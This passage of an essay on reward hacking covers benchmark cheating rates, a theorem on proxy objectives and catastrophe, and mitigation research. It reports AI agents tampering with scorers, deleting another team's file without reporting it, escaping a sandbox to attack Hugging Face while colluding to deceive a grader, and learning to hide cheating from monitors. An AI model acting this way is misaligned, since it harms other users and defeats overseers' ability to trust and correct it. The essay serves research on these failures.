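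Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This resembles the robot that breaks a vase because its instructions mentioned only tidiness. The published rates therefore combine failures that fit different claims about why rewards are hard to specify.

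Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Which claim the cheating supports

Both o3 and the models that Kouremetis explicitly warned had information about what people wanted, but their behavior didn't follow it. o3 could say that its method wasn't what the user intended. These cases don't fit a simple version of the encoding claim, in which a system does the wrong thing because nobody managed to convey the right one.

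A weaker version of the explanation about encoding values still holds. The model had the information about what was intended, but the reward did not include it, because nobody had turned "solve this the way I meant" into a check that a computer could run. Many developers use a second model to judge whether a solution is honest, but its verdict is another proxy, which has to stay accurate when a model is trained against it. The remaining difficulty is therefore robustness, even when the thing the judge has to recognize is hard to define.

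To separate the robustness claim from the motivation claim, we need to know what behavior the training checks rewarded. If they rewarded cheating, a model that cheats is doing what it was trained to do, and the fault lies in the reward. If every training check was sound and the model cheats only when a later check is weak, the reward was correct and the fault lies in what the model learned from it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, between reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They attribute the attack on Hugging Face largely to badly configured training environments, which would make it a failure of the reward.

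Outsiders can't apply this test to most commercial models, because developers don't publish their training environments. The rates that METR, AISI and Gray Swan measured are therefore compatible with both claims. Controlled experiments are more informative. When Jose and Stastny trained some models on tasks with all the vulnerabilities fixed, misbehavior showed no comparable rise, which so far favors the view that the bad reward caused the damage. The inoculation results suggest that motivation also matters, since two models with the same reward and the same rate of cheating turned out very differently. That reward was faulty, whereas the motivation claim is strictly about correct rewards. But if a reward doesn't determine what a model becomes even when the model earns it almost every time, there is little reason to expect a correct reward to do so.

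Researchers could also change what counts toward the score and see whether the model's behavior changes too. A model that only has a habit of taking shortcuts should take them even when nobody is grading, whereas one that aims for a high grade should stop when honest work scores just as high and look for new shortcuts when the grader changes. In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions shifted the remaining cheating from one general method to another. This shift is expected if the model aims to pass, but a flexible enough habit might also produce it.

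### A theorem about fixed objectives

Almost all these cheats did little damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) examines when the same mechanism would be disastrous. It opens with the encoding claim, that human preferences are too complex to codify, but its main result is about what a very capable system does with the imperfect objective it has.

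In the model, a designer has a true reward r\* that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent has no access to r\* and instead receives a proxy that the designer fixes in advance. The proxy may be hand-written code, a network trained on human comparisons, or a score derived from a constitution. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

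Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the best average result an agent can get when it knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The second, the primordial value, is the result when an agent knows everything about the environment but maximizes a reward unrelated to what anyone wants. This value is close to zero because the agent rearranges the world to suit that reward, and most possible arrangements of the world are worth nothing to people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two values.

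The main theorem gives the least information about r\* that a proxy must contain to keep such an agent above the threshold. Writing I for that information in bits,

I ≥ D(t, v) / p.

Here t is the safety threshold, and v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D(t, v) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities t and v. It is large when safe results are rare among arbitrary ones. p is the "attainability" of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance that an expert agent could bring that outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments that might be real.

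To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose t is 0.5 and v is 0.001. D is then only about 4 bits. But if no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, over 6,000 times as much as the rankings behind InstructGPT could have contained.

Most of that number comes from p. If a designer describes only one safe outcome, it will probably turn out to be impossible, and the agent will then choose among the outcomes the designer didn't describe. The designer therefore needs a contingency plan, a list long enough that at least one safe outcome on it is likely to be achievable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the list needs about a billion entries. In the paper's example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the complete record of everything the software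 will ever encounter. One such record might take terabytes to specify, and the plan might need millions or billions of them.

This argument closely resembles Yudkowsky's argument about safe wishes, but it uses a probability where his has a genie taking an unforeseen route. In both, the claims about encoding and robustness depend on each other. A short message would suffice if preferences were simple, and the missing information would do little harm unless the agent could reach any attainable outcome.

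### Why less capability can be better

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a very poor proxy can be useful if the agent does not optimize it too hard. They start with a random choice among the policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing. A parameter λ, the optimization pressure, then shifts the choice toward policies with a higher proxy reward, while a KL penalty limits the shift. For any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

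Suppose an agent starts with a million and one plans that look alike in advance. Half a million have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. Another half million have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. The last plan is disastrous, with a true value of −1, but it mistakenly gets a proxy reward of 20. With the penalty, the agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward).

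| Optimization pressure λ | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 99.6% | −0.99 |

At low optimization pressure, the proxy's correct preference between the two large groups outweighs its one error, but at high pressure the error determines the outcome. Gao and colleagues measured a milder version of this rise and fall. The result justifies common precautions such as stopping training early and keeping a model close to its starting point, but these also limit how much good the system can do. The result doesn't provide a general way to find the safe level of pressure in advance.

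### How well the theorem fits models trained on human text

The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one explosion is bad would learn nothing about another. Human values aren't independent in this way, and a language model's training text contains a great deal about which outcomes resemble each other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. The agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the chance that some outcome in a given group is attainable.

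They argue that this barely helps because similar outcomes are about equally attainable, so a group would be no easier to reach than any of its members. That seems doubtful for the broad groups people use. "The grid stays on and nobody is hurt" covers a vast number of detailed records. A capable agent can almost certainly produce one of them, although it could almost never produce a particular one chosen in advance. If such a group had a 90% chance of being attainable, the minimum in the example above would fall from 4 billion bits to fewer than 5. This wouldn't prove that so little information is enough, but the theorem would no longer show that the amount needed is prohibitive.

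The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what can be achieved. But human values developed in this world, and people mostly want things it can provide, such as food, company and working electricity. Human text contains information about both the world and human values, so a proxy built from a language model begins with much more relevant information than a designer's message could add. The theorem measures the information needed to describe values in full, which is much more than the information needed to pick them out of a good model of people.

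This doesn't make the proxy safe under unlimited optimization. If a model's grasp of "nobody is hurt" has errors, an agent that can reach any outcome may find them, just as the camera plan exploited an error in the office robot's reward. The objection does remove the argument based on the quantity of information. The danger would then depend on how errors are distributed over the outcomes a strong optimizer can reach, which the theorem doesn't address.

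Marklund and colleagues make two further assumptions that matter in practice. The first is that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world, whereas human feedback during training can correct it, as the Atari experiments showed. The second is that the agent maximizes the proxy. They note that companies usually train a model for a limited time and then deploy it with frozen parameters, so it isn't explicitly maximizing anything. They leave open when such a system would behave as if it were. That question is part of the motivation claim, and the answer determines how far their theorem applies to the models people now use.

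### A permanent flaw or an engineering fault

Researchers who look at the same evidence disagree about whether ordinary engineering can stop models from cheating. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it can't. They adapt a result from economics that workers neglect the parts of a job their employer doesn't measure. Similarly, they argue, an agent with limited effort will put too little into the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. They add that giving an agent more tools worsens the problem, because every pair of tools can interact. Suppose quality has one aspect for each tool and one for every five pairs of tools, and developers can run only one check per tool. They can then check 10 of 19 aspects with 10 tools, but only 100 of 1,090 with 100 tools.

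The argument gives a good reason to expect that evaluators will always lag behind, but it shows less than the word "inevitable" suggests. It compares the agent's effort with a perfect allocation and counts any shortfall, however small, as distortion. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs therefore fits the theorem as well as one that cheats in 62.8%. In the main model, effort also never reduces quality, so optimization can't leave anyone worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

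People who expect engineering to reduce cheating can point to the differences between models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, "and not just raw capability". In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, the rate doesn't always fall with each new model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 AISI test runs per model, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 14.1% with GPT-5.4 to 11.4% with GPT-5.5, then rose to 12.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

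Meek and colleagues suggest a simple repair that works on a model that has already been trained. They studied 103 recorded attempts by Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, at programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. By comparing the network's internal activity when it reasoned toward a cheat with its activity when it declined one, they found a direction that separates the two. They then set a ceiling on activity in that direction. If the ceiling is 2, the method reduces an activity of 5 to 2 and leaves an activity of 1 unchanged. This reduced cheating significantly with no comparable loss of ability, and it also worked on tasks outside programming. When they translated the direction into words, the results included "trick" and "disguised". The network evidently distinguishes a trick from a solution, which is more evidence that it doesn't lack the concept.

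The main worry about all such repairs is that they may hide cheating from the people who measure it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in March 2025 that penalizing a model for reasoning openly about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it. Meek and colleagues likewise advise against training models on the signals that monitors use, and they apply their own method only after training. A falling cheating rate on a published test is evidence of improvement only to the extent that the test can still detect cheating.

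Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think lower rates of cheating would not solve the central problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that a system trained toward one thing will come to want something else. Their example is again evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy, and that taste led people to make sweeteners that provide none. This is the motivation claim, and it would hold even if every automatic check were perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect to see models that describe the user's wishes correctly and then ignore them. But one would expect the same behavior if developers had accidentally rewarded cheating, so the cheating supports their view less than it may seem to.

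Paul Christiano defended RLHF in 2023 as a useful first step, but by November 2026 he was much more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. His concern starts with the robustness claim, since the scores are a poor stand-in for help. It becomes the motivation claim if models come to care about the scores themselves, because a model that wants a high score has a reason to behave well only while the people checking its work can still tell whether it did.
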